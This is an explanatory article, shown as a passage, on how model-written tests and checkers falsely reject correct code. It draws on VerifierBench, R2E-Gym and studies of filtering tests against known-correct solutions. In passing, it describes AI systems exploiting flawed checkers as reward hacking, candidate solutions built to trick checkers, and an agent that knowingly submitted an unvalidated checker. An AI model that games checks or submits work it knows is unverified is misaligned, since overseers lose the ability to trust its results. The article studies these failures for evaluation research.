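# When a judge's own test fails: deciding whether the code or the test is wrong

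## What a failing test can mean

Language models write many programs quickly, and those programs need checking. The usual check is a unit test, a short script that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Many tasks come without tests, so developers have a language model write them. This model, called the judge, reads the task description, writes tests, runs them on a candidate program and scores the program by the results.

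A system may use the score to pick the best of a hundred candidates for one task, or a training run may use it to reward the model that wrote the program. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a self-improving system can tell whether an attempt succeeded only from the checker's verdict. If the checker has a flaw, the system therefore optimises for exploiting it.

To write a test, the judge has to work out the right answer itself, and it can get that wrong. Here is a function that should return true if a text starts with any of the prefixes in a list, followed by a test of it:

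```python
def starts_with_any(text, prefixes):
    return any(text.startswith(p) for p in prefixes)

assert starts_with_any("hello world", ["h", "he", "world"]) == False
```

The function is correct. It returns True because the text starts with "h". The test fails because its writer took "any" to mean "all" and wrongly expected False. *CASCADE* (2026), a paper on finding mismatches between code and its documentation, gives this misreading as an example of a wrong test.

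If a correct program fails because the test is wrong, a judge that trusts the test will reject the program. This is a false rejection, while accepting a wrong program is a false acceptance. Gaps in a test suite lead to false acceptances, and wrong tests lead mostly to false rejections. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that false rejections are hard to avoid because a checker has to accept every valid solution, while a programmer needs only one.

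So when a test fails, the code may be wrong, the test may be wrong, or both may be. The last case is easy to forget. Suppose a candidate has a bug that makes it check only the first prefix in the list. It fails the test above because "hello world" does start with "h". The verdict "wrong program" is then right by luck. But the failure message gives False as the expected result when True is correct, and a model that repairs the program from that message will move it further from the task. Worse, a candidate that misreads "any" as "all", as the test does, passes.

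### The ways a test can be wrong

The simplest fault in a test is a wrong expected value. In *Advancing Bug Detection in Fastjson2 with Large Language Models*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models write tests for Fastjson2, Alibaba's library for parsing JSON, a common text format for data. One test parsed an object with one entry, then asserted that its size was 0. A test can also be wrong about exceptions. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) has a separate category for tests that expect an exception when the correct program throws none, or that expect the wrong type of exception.

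A test may also require something that the task does not. In *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), graduate students sorted 100 invalid model-written tests by cause, and the largest group, with 28 tests, expected behaviour that was not in the specification. For example, a test may check that a function sorts a list in place when the description only says to return a sorted list. Yin and colleagues found a judge that rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task because the list of permitted tools it had written left out a harmless read-only query.

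People write such tests too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that takes its tasks and tests from the history of real software projects. One of the audit's four main categories of fault is "overly strict tests". Developers wrote these tests to validate one particular change, and the tests enforce details of it that the prompt leaves out. One of the authoring rules that Zhang and colleagues give their judge is meant to prevent this, for example by having tests check the type of an error and not its exact message.

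It can be unclear whether the code or the test is wrong. In 12 of the 100 cases in *Consistency Meets Verification*, the students traced the fault to an ambiguous or incomplete task description. In such cases, whether the test is wrong depends on whether it is judged against what the task's author wrote or what the author meant.

When a test's input is invalid, the expected output may not exist. If the task promises a non-empty list and the test supplies an empty one, the judge learns nothing about the program from a crash. In the tests that Zhong and colleagues examined, the main cause of exceptions was a JSON string that was malformed or didn't fit the data type the test had defined. A parser that throws an exception on malformed text is working correctly.

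A test can also fail because its script is broken and stops before it checks anything, for example because of a missing import, a wrong file path, or a call to a function that doesn't exist. *CVeDRL* (2026), which trains a small model to write tests, counts these scripts separately from tests that run but expect the wrong output. This helps because a judge can often recognise a broken script from the error trace without knowing the right answer, while a wrong expected value leaves no such trace.

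How common each fault is depends heavily on the setting. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) classifies 435 failed attempts to write a test that fails on a buggy program and passes once developers have fixed it. It attributes 258 to mechanical causes, chiefly environment errors (120) and wrong calls to a library (101), and only 19 to a misunderstood requirement. In the hundred tests from *Consistency Meets Verification*, which mostly concern single functions, unrequested behaviour and misread logic made up more than half. Part of the difference comes from the tools, though, since 81 of the 120 environment errors came from one pairing of an agent framework with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

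Finally, a test can be unstable, passing on one run and failing on the next with the same program. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for coding agents, traces nine of the 18 false positives from its machine-written suites to limits on time or memory. The real historical fix failed those tests on some runs. Replacing the time limit with a limit on the amount of work removes the problem. Repeated runs are the standard way to find unstable tests, and *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) uses them on model-written tests for database systems.

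### How much a failure says about the code

How far a failure should count against the code depends on how often the code and the tests are right to begin with. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, a method for choosing among candidates with unreliable tests, set up a model with four probabilities:

- *c*, the probability that a candidate is correct;
- *t*, the probability that a test is correct;
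- $\theta_1$, the probability that a wrong candidate passes a correct test;
- $\theta_0$, the probability that a wrong candidate passes a wrong test.

(They write $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ for *c* and *t*.) A correct candidate passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so it needs no further probabilities. $\theta_1$, the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, can be fairly large because many bugs show up only on particular inputs. $\theta_0$, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test, is usually small because the program has to make the matching mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that $\theta_0$ can rise when a model misinterprets the task in the same way in both code and tests.

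The rule about correct candidates is an idealisation that assumes all correct programs behave alike and no test is unstable. A test that requires in-place sorting breaks the first assumption, because a correct program that sorts in place will pass and one that doesn't will fail. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) notes that a later system, BACE, gives a correct program some chance of passing a wrong test. The simpler rule is enough to show the main effect.

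Assume also that errors in the code and errors in the tests are independent. A failure can then arise in two ways. The candidate is correct and the test is wrong, which happens with probability *c*(1 − *t*). Or the candidate is wrong, which has probability 1 − *c*, and it fails either a correct test, with probability *t*(1 − $\theta_1$), or a wrong one, with probability (1 − *t*)(1 − $\theta_0$). Bayes' rule divides the first route by the total:

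$$P(\text{code correct} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{c(1-t)}{c(1-t) + (1-c)\,[\,t(1-\theta_1) + (1-t)(1-\theta_0)\,]}$$

If *t* = 0.9, $\theta_1$ = 0.4 and $\theta_0$ = 0.1, a correct candidate fails a random test 10% of the time and a wrong candidate fails it 63% of the time. The table shows how the results of 1,000 runs, each of one candidate on one test, change as the candidates get better.

| *c* | Failures | Correct code, wrong test | Wrong code, correct test | Both wrong | Share of failures on correct code |
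|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 524 | 20 | 432 | 72 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 259 | 70 | 162 | 27 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 153 | 90 | 54 | 9 | 59% |

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of a current judge. The values of *c* and *t* are round figures. The two $\theta$ values are the defaults in Chen and colleagues' simulations, which they based on the output of CodeGen, an early code model, on a set of short Python problems.

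The tests are equally good in every row; only the amount of wrong code, and so the number of deserved failures, changes. Once *c* passes about 0.86, a program that fails is more likely to be correct than wrong. Better tests lower the share of failures that fall on correct code, to only about 13% when *t* is 0.99 and *c* is 0.9. This share depends roughly on the tests' error rate relative to the code's, so a judge that is good enough now may not be once the programs improve.

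A failure also makes it more likely that the test is wrong. Including cases where both the code and the test are wrong, the test is wrong in 37% of failures at *c* = 0.7 and 65% at *c* = 0.9, up from 10% before the test is run. *BACE* (2026) uses test results to update both the probability that each program is correct and the probability that each test is correct. If a program is unlikely enough to be correct, its passing a test lowers the probability that the test is correct.

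With weak models, a failure often means that both the code and the test are wrong. Chen and colleagues' defaults for CodeGen also include *c* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.3, and at those values both are wrong in about 64% of failures, so it makes little sense to ask which one is at fault.

Something similar to the bottom row of the table has happened in practice, with tests that people wrote. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that o3, a strong model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Of these, 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. That figure is close to the 59% above only by coincidence, and it counts problems rather than single failures.

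### All tests, or a share of them

A judge rarely runs just one test, and the rule for combining results can make wrong tests more harmful. Suppose a judge writes ten tests, each independently correct with probability 0.9, and accepts a program only if it passes all ten. A correct program is accepted only if every test is correct, which has probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty tests, the probability falls to about 12%, so adding tests makes the judge reject more correct programs.

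All the candidates for a task usually face the same ten tests, so the 35% is the chance that none of those tests is wrong. In the other 65% of tasks, the judge rejects every correct candidate, and generating more candidates doesn't help.

The strict rule does keep out almost all wrong programs. With the values above, a wrong program passes a random test 37% of the time, so it would pass all ten about once in 20,000 tries. The alternative is to score programs by the share of tests they pass, as *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) does when it estimates how far to trust a generated program. A correct program then averages 90% and a wrong one 37%. If the judge accepts any program that passes at least seven of the ten tests, it keeps almost 99% of correct programs and lets in about 4% of wrong ones. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative, but they show how much of the harm comes from the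 scoring rule rather than the tests.

Both rules also serve as training rewards. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares them and finds that rewarding the share of tests passed speeds up early learning but does not improve final performance.

The share of tests passed is weaker evidence than this arithmetic suggests, because real bugs are not spread evenly over the tests. A program that mishandles only the empty list may fail one test in ten, which gives it the same 90% as a correct program that fails one wrong test. No threshold on the share can separate the two, so the judge has to look at the failing test itself.

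Wrong tests are concentrated in certain suites, because a judge that misreads a task is likely to repeat the misreading in test after test. Yin and colleagues found that most false rejections in the records they analysed came from checkers that accepted no solution. In the extreme case, nine suites in ten are entirely correct and the tenth is entirely wrong. The average test is still right 90% of the time, but if a program must pass every test, a correct one is accepted with probability 90%, rather than the 35% expected when errors are spread evenly. On the remaining tasks it fails every test, so scoring by the share of tests passed also gives it zero.

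## How often model-written tests reject correct code: VerifierBench and R2E-Gym

Measuring how often a judge's tests reject correct code requires a set of correct programs, ideally several different ones for each task. VerifierBench, published by Yin and colleagues in October 2026, provides such a set. It has 222 tasks and 4,993 candidate solutions, 1,566 valid and 3,427 invalid. For each task, a model writes a checker, a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any solution. The model gets the same instruction and environment as a model that has to solve the task. It can try the checker on its own solutions, but it never sees the 4,993 candidates.

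Forty-seven of the tasks require a code change and come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The others require an agent to call software tools correctly (95) or bring an environment, such as a shop's order records, into the right state (80). A checker for a code task can apply the patch, run the project's tests, add its own tests and inspect the text of the patch, so it can go wrong in more ways than a list of inputs and expected outputs.

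Each task has one reference solution. The benchmark adds 1,344 valid variants, 840 with cosmetic changes and 504 that use a different implementation or reach the result another way. Most of the invalid candidates are ordinary failures: unfinished work, missing parts, near misses, and changes that break something else. Another 798 are attempts to trick the checker.

Rejecting a candidate labeled correct is a mistake only if the label is right, so Yin and colleagues audited the labels. They ran each source benchmark's own checker on every candidate, compared its decision with the label they had assigned when they built the candidate, and settled disagreements by checking the task's requirements. They repeated runs to see whether decisions changed. They also damaged the benchmarks' checkers in 1,410 ways, such as deleting a required check, and confirmed that each change altered the decision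 on at least one candidate.

The audit removed 45 of the original 267 tasks. It removed all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. It also removed three SWE-bench tasks because a patch that changed nothing could get full credit. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a label and a benchmark's checker can still both be wrong. The code tasks depend on the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and an audit by OpenAI found flaws in many of that benchmark's hardest problems.

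### Acceptance and rejection rates

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same agent framework, Pi. Every model was worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. The models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra ranked first when both rates counted equally, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. The table shows a selection of the models, including those with the highest and lowest value for each rate.

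| Model | Valid accepted, all tasks | Invalid rejected, all tasks | Valid accepted, code tasks | Invalid rejected, code tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 50.6% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
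| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 6.4% | 88.0% |

Each of these rates is the share of a task's candidates that got the right final verdict, averaged over tasks. The rates don't measure how many tests were faulty.

On the 47 code tasks, the checkers written by the 19 models accepted an average of 40.2% of valid solutions and rejected 90.6% of invalid ones. Few models were near the 40.2% average. The two best accepted nearly 80%, while GPT-5.1's checkers accepted no valid patches. Tasks about the state of an environment were harder, with an average acceptance of 27.7% and no model above 50%. Tool calls were much easier, at 79.2%.

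Unusual approaches explain only some of the rejections of correct code. GPT-6-astra's checkers accepted 57% of the alternative implementations, compared with 68% of the cosmetic variants and 69% of the reference solutions, so they rejected almost a third of the solutions even when the approach was familiar.

The agent framework also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.8% acceptance and 90.4% rejection in Claude Code, the best result among the 36 combinations of model and framework. GPT-5.6-sol had 56.8% acceptance in Pi but only 32.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Each combination wrote only one set of checkers, so small differences between them mean little.

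Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. Checkers written by ordinary coding agents accepted 30% to 42% of the reference solutions, and those written by Veritas, their own system, accepted 45%. Yin and colleagues had dropped Terminal-Bench because its official tests could pass incorrect solutions. That fault matters less here because the checkers were judging the benchmark's own reference solutions.

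### Missing decisions

A valid solution can also go unaccepted because the checker crashes, runs out of time, or returns something other than PASS or FAIL, or because the model did not deliver a checker. Yin and colleagues count all of these against the model. Depending on the model, explicit rejections make up 57.1% to 100% of the valid solutions its checkers did not accept.

This changes how some models compare. Of the 1,566 valid candidates, GPT-6-astra's checkers accepted 1,012, rejected 545 and left 9 undecided. Kimi K3's accepted 1,069, rejected 354 and left 143 undecided. Kimi K3's checkers accepted only slightly more candidates, but they produced about a third fewer false rejections. A system can detect a missing decision and try again, whereas a false FAIL looks the same as a correct one.

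Some of the explicit rejections are actually breakdowns, because a checker that catches its own internal error and then returns FAIL counts as having rejected the solution.

### Checkers that reject everything

Yin and colleagues analysed records covering nine models. For each model, between 87.9% and 96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that returned FAIL on every candidate for their task, valid or not.

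GPT-6-astra also wrote four further sets of checkers, in two frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort. In the set written with Pi at low effort, 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything, which gave them 0% on valid solutions and 100% on invalid ones. The whole set accepted an average of 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones. Without those 75 checkers, the averages are about 97% and 92%. Most of the checkers are therefore good, but about a third are worthless and inflate the average rejection rate.

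The harm done by a checker that fails every candidate depends on how it is used. If a system uses it to rank candidates, they all tie, and the system can choose among them another way. If the system uses it to decide what to accept or reward, the task produces no accepted solutions or rewards. When every candidate fails, there is good reason to inspect the checker, although a hard task with no correct candidates would give the same result.

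### Self-tests that only confirm

Why does a capable model hand in a checker that rejects every correct solution? One of the code tasks, Django-11734, shows how this can happen even after careful testing. Django is a Python framework for building websites, and the task is to fix database queries in which a reference to an outer query points to the wrong model when it appears inside an `exclude()` call. One GPT-6-astra checker first looks at which files a patch changes. It rejects the patch if any path meets this condition:

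```python
path.endswith((
    'conftest.py', 'sitecustomize.py',
    '__init__.py'))
```

Keeping patches from interfering with the tests is a reasonable aim, but most Python packages also use `__init__.py` as an ordinary source file. Django keeps code for its database fields in `django/db/models/fields/__init__.py`, and the task doesn't forbid changing it. All four valid patches in the benchmark change that file, so the checker rejects them before it runs any code.

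The agent had tested its checker on a patch it meant to be correct, an incorrect patch and an empty patch. The first runs failed because of a compatibility problem in starting a subprocess, malformed patch headers and an environment that the agent had not reset between runs. After the agent fixed these problems one by one, the checker returned PASS, FAIL and FAIL, as it should. But the agent's correct patch changed a different file, `query.py`, so it never triggered the rule about file names.

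More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because any number of correct patches to `query.py` would pass, and a checker that rejects an incorrect patch gives the right answer even if its reason is wrong. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. They suggest tracing each condition in the checker back to a requirement of the task, then testing it with a solution that differs in some way the task allows, such as a fix in `fields/__init__.py`. They did not test how well this works.

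GPT-6-astra's other three checkers for the same task accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the rule was not needed to catch bad patches. The four valid patches are the same repair with surface variations, so the four false rejections amount to one mistake.

Yin and colleagues traced unjustified conditions of this sort in 16 of GPT-6-astra's checkers, from 12 tasks. For eight of them, including the Django checker, the self-tests used only solutions that the condition allowed. For the other eight, the agent never saw its checker accept a complete solution. Each time, it acknowledged this in its closing message and submitted the checker anyway. The researchers picked these cases to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split does not show how common each pattern is.

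Extra reasoning barely helped. In Pi, GPT-6-astra's combined score (acceptance plus rejection, minus 100) was 59.0 at low effort and 59.5 at high effort. But the agent exceeded its allowance of 20 runs in the task environment far more often at high effort, on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks compared with 4 at low effort. Exploring the task and testing the checker both used this allowance, so more exploration left fewer runs for testing.

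People's tests can go wrong for a similar reason. *AuraForge* reviews all 179 wrong verdicts from the security tests in its study. Of these, 124 were false rejections (106 from human-written suites and 18 from machine-written ones) and 55 were false acceptances. These counts alone don't show whether people or models write better tests, since that depends on how many verdicts each kind of suite gave. Several of the study's categories of error arose because whoever wrote the test had one implementation in mind, including tests that demand details of one particular fix and tests that try only a single point.

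### Toxic tests in R2E-Gym

When a system ranks candidate programs by the number of tests they pass, a wrong test that every candidate fails doesn't affect the ranking. A wrong test does harm when correct programs fail it and an incorrect one passes. CodeT, a 2022 method that uses generated tests to choose among programs, calls such tests toxic.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, measured toxic tests on problems from SWE-bench Verified. The models are old by now: an open model with 32 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned, wrote 26 candidate patches per problem, and a similar one wrote the tests. For one problem, let $P_c$ be the set of correct patches and $P_i$ the set of incorrect ones, and let $\text{Pass}(p,t)$ be 1 if patch *p* passes test *t* and 0 if it fails. Then

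$$\text{Toxic}(t) = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{p \in P_i} \text{Pass}(p,t) > \max_{p \in P_c} \text{Pass}(p,t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Since a patch can only pass or fail, the condition holds only when at least one incorrect patch passes and every correct patch fails. Jain and colleagues also define a distinguishing test, using the same formula with "not equal" in place of "greater than". Together, the two definitions sort all tests into four groups.

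| | Some correct patch passes | Every correct patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Some incorrect patch passes** | Does not distinguish | Distinguishes, but toxic |
| **Every incorrect patch fails** | Distinguishes, and helps | Does not distinguish |

The bottom right cell contains many wrong tests. Jain and colleagues found that a large share of the generated tests failed even on the reference patch, mainly because the tests had bugs or raised exceptions.

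For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished correct from incorrect patches. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small subset of problems. Both figures are rates per test, so they don't measure how often the system chose the wrong patch.

Toxic tests are rare, but the low share of distinguishing tests makes them more dangerous than their rarity suggests. Suppose a judge compares a correct patch with an incorrect one using ten tests, and nine give both patches the same result. The tenth test decides the comparison, and if it is toxic, the incorrect patch wins. The formula counts toxic tests as distinguishing, so the share of tests that help the judge is lower than the share that distinguish.

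Jain and colleagues also report how often the system chose a correct patch. It did so on 43.7% of problems when it ranked patches by tests alone, and on 42.8% when it used a second model's estimate of whether each patch was correct. The second model based its estimate on the patch and the record of how the coding agent had produced it. At least one of the 26 patches was correct on 64.4% of problems, so both methods often chose an incorrect patch when a correct one was available.

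Combining the tests with the second model's estimates worked better. Each passed test added one point to a patch's score, and the second model's estimate added between 0 and 1, enough to break a tie. This method chose a correct patch on 49.8% of problems. When the tests ranked only the patches that the second model had rated highest, the figure rose to 51.0%, a gain of about six of the benchmark's 500 problems. Jain and colleagues think the gain "likely" comes from limiting the effect of toxic tests.

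The scoring rule gives them some support. The second model's estimate can never outweigh a whole test, so an incorrect, low-rated patch can outscore a correct, high-rated one only by passing a generated test that the correct patch failed. The other possible explanation is that the system also discards patches that do worse than others on the project's existing tests, and narrowing the field first can change which patches survive that step. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

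The generated tests improved accuracy even though some of them were toxic. The system chose correctly on 47.4% of problems when it used only the project's existing tests and the second model, and on 51.0% when it added generated tests. This approach keeps doubtful tests but restricts which programs the tests can rank, whereas methods such as ConVerTest filter those tests out.

### Counting verdicts that wrong expected values change

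*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) directly counts the simplest fault, a wrong expected value, which the figures above do not isolate. Four models, each with four prompting strategies, wrote 14,320 test files for 895 complex Java functions. In 623 files, an assertion's expected value differed from the function's actual result. That is 4.4% of all files, or 15.6% of the 3,991 that the researchers excluded for failing or containing no real test.

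Shi and colleagues assumed in their count that the existing code was correct. This makes sense for regression tests, which are meant to detect later changes in behaviour, but a judge cannot assume it. They would therefore count a test as wrong if it correctly exposed a bug in the function, and as right if it copied the bug into its expected value. The models also saw the function's code while writing the tests, so they could often work out what it returned without working out what it should return. The 4.4% is a rate per test file, so it doesn't measure how many correct programs a judge would reject.

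*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind B4) comes much closer to that. In its experiment, models wrote tests from the task description alone. The tasks came from HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with thorough reference tests, and the researchers collected 1,560 programs that passed those tests and 904 that failed. A generated suite accepted a program only if every assertion held. Suites from four sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of open models, accepted between 19% and 42% of the correct programs and rejected at least 94% of the incorrect ones.

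In a separate run with the 14-billion-parameter version, Chen and colleagues looked at why the suites failed. Of 164 suites, one per problem, 34 accepted the reference solution and 15 crashed. The remaining 115, or 70%, ran properly but rejected the correct reference solution because of a wrong assertion.

The researchers then kept the inputs but replaced each wrong expected value with the value that the reference solution returned. The share of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 20.7% to 69.0%. To check that this repair had not simply made the suites lenient, the researchers ran the repaired suites on other programs, and the suites still rejected 94.6% of the incorrect ones. The model had chosen inputs that expose bugs but had predicted the wrong outputs for them. Every suite that still rejected the reference solution required an exception on some input that the task description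 did not mention, which changing the expected values cannot fix.

Like the VerifierBench checkers, these suites tend to be either good or useless. Those that accepted the reference solution wrongly rejected at most about 5% of other correct programs, so discarding every suite that fails a known-correct program removes most false rejections.

Newer models do better, but not reliably. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's test suites accepted 36% of correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44%. Chen and colleagues also compared reasoning off with reasoning at a low setting on 80 of the problems. With low reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's acceptance rate rose from 49% to 79%, while GPT-5.1's fell from 39% to 32%, a drop small enough to be chance. Acceptance rates also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 29% to 51% across four prompts for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

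On these short problems, the same models judged programs better by reading them than by running tests they had written and rejecting any program that failed. Chen and colleagues showed the models a task and a program and asked whether the program was correct. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a judge accepts most correct programs and few incorrect ones. The largest Qwen2.5 model scored 0.90 by reading the program and 0.59 by running its own tests. Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning scored 0.96 and 0.86.

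Part of the high rejection rate comes from requiring a program to pass every assertion. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used the same 164 problems but ranked five programs of varying quality by the share of ten generated tests that each passed. With tests from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the best program ranked first 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which used the strict rule, suites from the same model accepted only 10% of correct programs. With tests from the largest Qwen2.5 model, the best program ranked first 78% of the time, while the strict rule accepted 42% of correct programs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and candidate programs. Ranking is also easier than accepting or rejecting, since a correct program that fails three of ten tests still ranks first if the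 others fail more.

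## Checking tests against solutions known to be correct

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the researchers repaired test suites with the outputs of a reference solution. That repair relies on differential testing, which means running two programs on the same input and comparing their outputs. With a trusted reference solution, it takes four steps:

1. Choose an input that the task allows.
2. Run the reference solution on it and record the output.
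3. Run the candidate on the same input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

A difference between the candidate's output and the reference's proves the candidate wrong only if the reference is right, the input is valid and the task permits no other output. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends that people inspect the specific case, rather than assume the candidate is wrong, when these conditions are uncertain.

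A reference solution can also correct a wrong test. The wrong test of `starts_with_any`, the prefix function in the first section, expects False, but a reference solution returns True, so the judge can keep the input and replace the expected output. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build training data from 4,977 programming problems with one reference solution each. It took only the inputs from a model's tests, dropped any on which the reference crashed or printed nothing, and used the reference's outputs as the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 1.4 to 184.

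The judge can instead discard any test that the reference solution fails. This also works for test scripts with no single expected value to replace, but it throws away the input, which may have been good at exposing bugs.

With a reference solution, a judge can also search for inputs on which a candidate goes wrong. For the string "hello world", a version of `starts_with_any` that checks only the first prefix agrees with the reference when the prefixes are "h", "he" and "world", but not when they are "x" and "h". *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes PatchDiff, a study that finds such differences automatically. People then inspect the differences and can label a case as uncertain.

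Reference solutions exist mainly for problems that somebody has already solved, so researchers use them to build benchmarks and training sets. A judge facing a new task has to write its own reference solution, which may also be wrong.

### Testing the tests on many human solutions

A single reference solution may contain a bug, so it helps to have many. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used hundreds per problem. They wanted to train models to write fast code, but first they needed tests that reliably reject wrong code. They started from CodeContests, a DeepMind collection of about 12,000 competitive programming problems with human-submitted solutions labeled correct or incorrect. After removing unsuitable problems and rerunning the solutions on the original tests, they had 3,928 problems with about 938,000 correct Python solutions (an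 average of 239 per problem) and 1.49 million incorrect ones.

The correct solutions serve as positive controls, a laboratory term for samples that should give a positive result. If many of them fail a new test, the test may be wrong. The incorrect solutions are negative controls, which a good set of tests should reject.

In this system, the model writes ten small programs per problem, each of which generates a batch of 15 inputs. The system runs up to ten correct human solutions on each batch and accepts the batch only if at least two of them give identical outputs on all 15 inputs. The shared outputs become the expected outputs, so the model never predicts an output. About 73% of the batches met this condition, which gave 430,215 new tests.

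Most other solutions can still fail a test on which two solutions agree, so Chambon and colleagues then filtered the tests against all the correct solutions. They removed tests on which more than 20% of these solutions ran out of time, and then tests on which more than 40% crashed or gave a wrong output. The first step could remove at most 25% of a problem's new tests and the second at most 30% of the remainder, for a maximum of 47.5% overall. If more tests crossed a threshold than the limit allowed, the system first removed those that the largest number of correct solutions failed.

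The system then uses the surviving tests to check the solutions. It removes any solution labeled correct that fails one of the tests, and any solution labeled incorrect that passes them all. Finally, it drops the whole problem if fewer than five correct solutions remain, if more than a quarter of the correct solutions were removed, or if more than 5% of the incorrect solutions pass. Chambon and colleagues chose these thresholds after studying individual cases by hand.

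On a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had received new tests, the unfiltered tests reduced the average share of incorrect solutions that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. But they also reduced the average share of correct solutions that passed from 99.99% to 89.98%. This loss was uneven. The share did not change on 121 problems, but it fell by more than 50 percentage points on 20. So even when human solutions supply the expected outputs, new tests can reject a tenth of the programs labeled correct. In the full collection, this stage of filtering removed 867 of the 3,928 problems.

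### When a test and the correct solutions disagree

Some of those rejections were justified. Chambon and colleagues examined a smaller set of problems by hand, seven of which are in the table. All the correct solutions had passed the original tests.

| Problem | Correct solutions that pass with the new tests | Incorrect solutions that pass, before and after | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/103 | 98.3% | 32.9% → 0% | Valid tests; three "correct" solutions had bugs |
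| train/20 | 92.7% | 0% → 0% | Valid tests; more "correct" solutions had bugs |
| train/77 | 80.5% | 20.3% → 3.0% | Hard problem with details the original tests missed |
| train/97 | 48.0% | 27.6% → 0% | An input violates the specification |
| train/86 | 48.2% | 6.7% → 0.1% | Some inputs are invalid or ambiguous |
| train/88 | 18.2% | 2.0% → 0% | Unresolved |
| train/67 | 11.8% | 5.3% → 0% | Inputs too large, so correct solutions time out |

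On train/103, the best case, the new tests caught 26 incorrect solutions that had previously passed, and rejected only three "correct" ones, all of which were actually wrong. On train/97 the tests were just as good at rejecting incorrect solutions, but they also rejected 13 of the 25 correct ones because a test input broke the task's rules. Both sets of tests would look perfect if they were checked only against incorrect solutions.

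The way programs fail sometimes reveals the cause. On train/67, only two of the 17 correct solutions passed, and the failures were mostly timeouts, which suggests that the inputs are too big for a test of correctness. The failures on train/88 don't point to a cause. Nine of its 11 correct solutions failed, and too few passed even after tests were deleted up to the cap. Chambon and colleagues found no large group of tests that a large group of correct solutions passed, so they removed the problem.

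A conflict like this can mean that the tests are wrong or that the solutions share a bug. The solutions were all labeled correct because they passed tests, and a bug that those tests can't detect may survive in many of them, especially if people tend to solve the problem the same way. The number of failures doesn't distinguish the two cases, because either one could make nine of 11 solutions fail.

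The original tests may also have affected which solutions served as controls. Chambon and colleagues reran the "correct" solutions and discarded any that failed an original test, but their filters never remove original tests. If an original test is wrong, only solutions that make the matching mistake remain.

They suggest looking at which tests reject which solutions. If several different tests reject the same family of similar solutions, those solutions probably miss a case. If one isolated test rejects many correct solutions, the test is more likely to be too slow, outside the specification or ambiguous. They write that a system would have to group the solutions and the tests and analyze the groups together to apply this properly. They did not build such a system, and dropped the doubtful problems instead. Dropping problems is practical when there are thousands to choose from, but a judge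 with one program to assess has to give some answer.

Removing the worst tests first can also remove a valid test. Suppose half the "correct" solutions share a bug and one new test exposes it. The test is valid and more informative than any other, but half the controls fail it, which is above the 40% threshold, so it is among the first removed. The rule works only when most of the controls are correct.

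### Requiring wrong code to fail

A test that accepts every program will also accept a correct solution, so this alone doesn't make a test useful. Two training methods from 2026 therefore also require a test to reject at least one wrong program.

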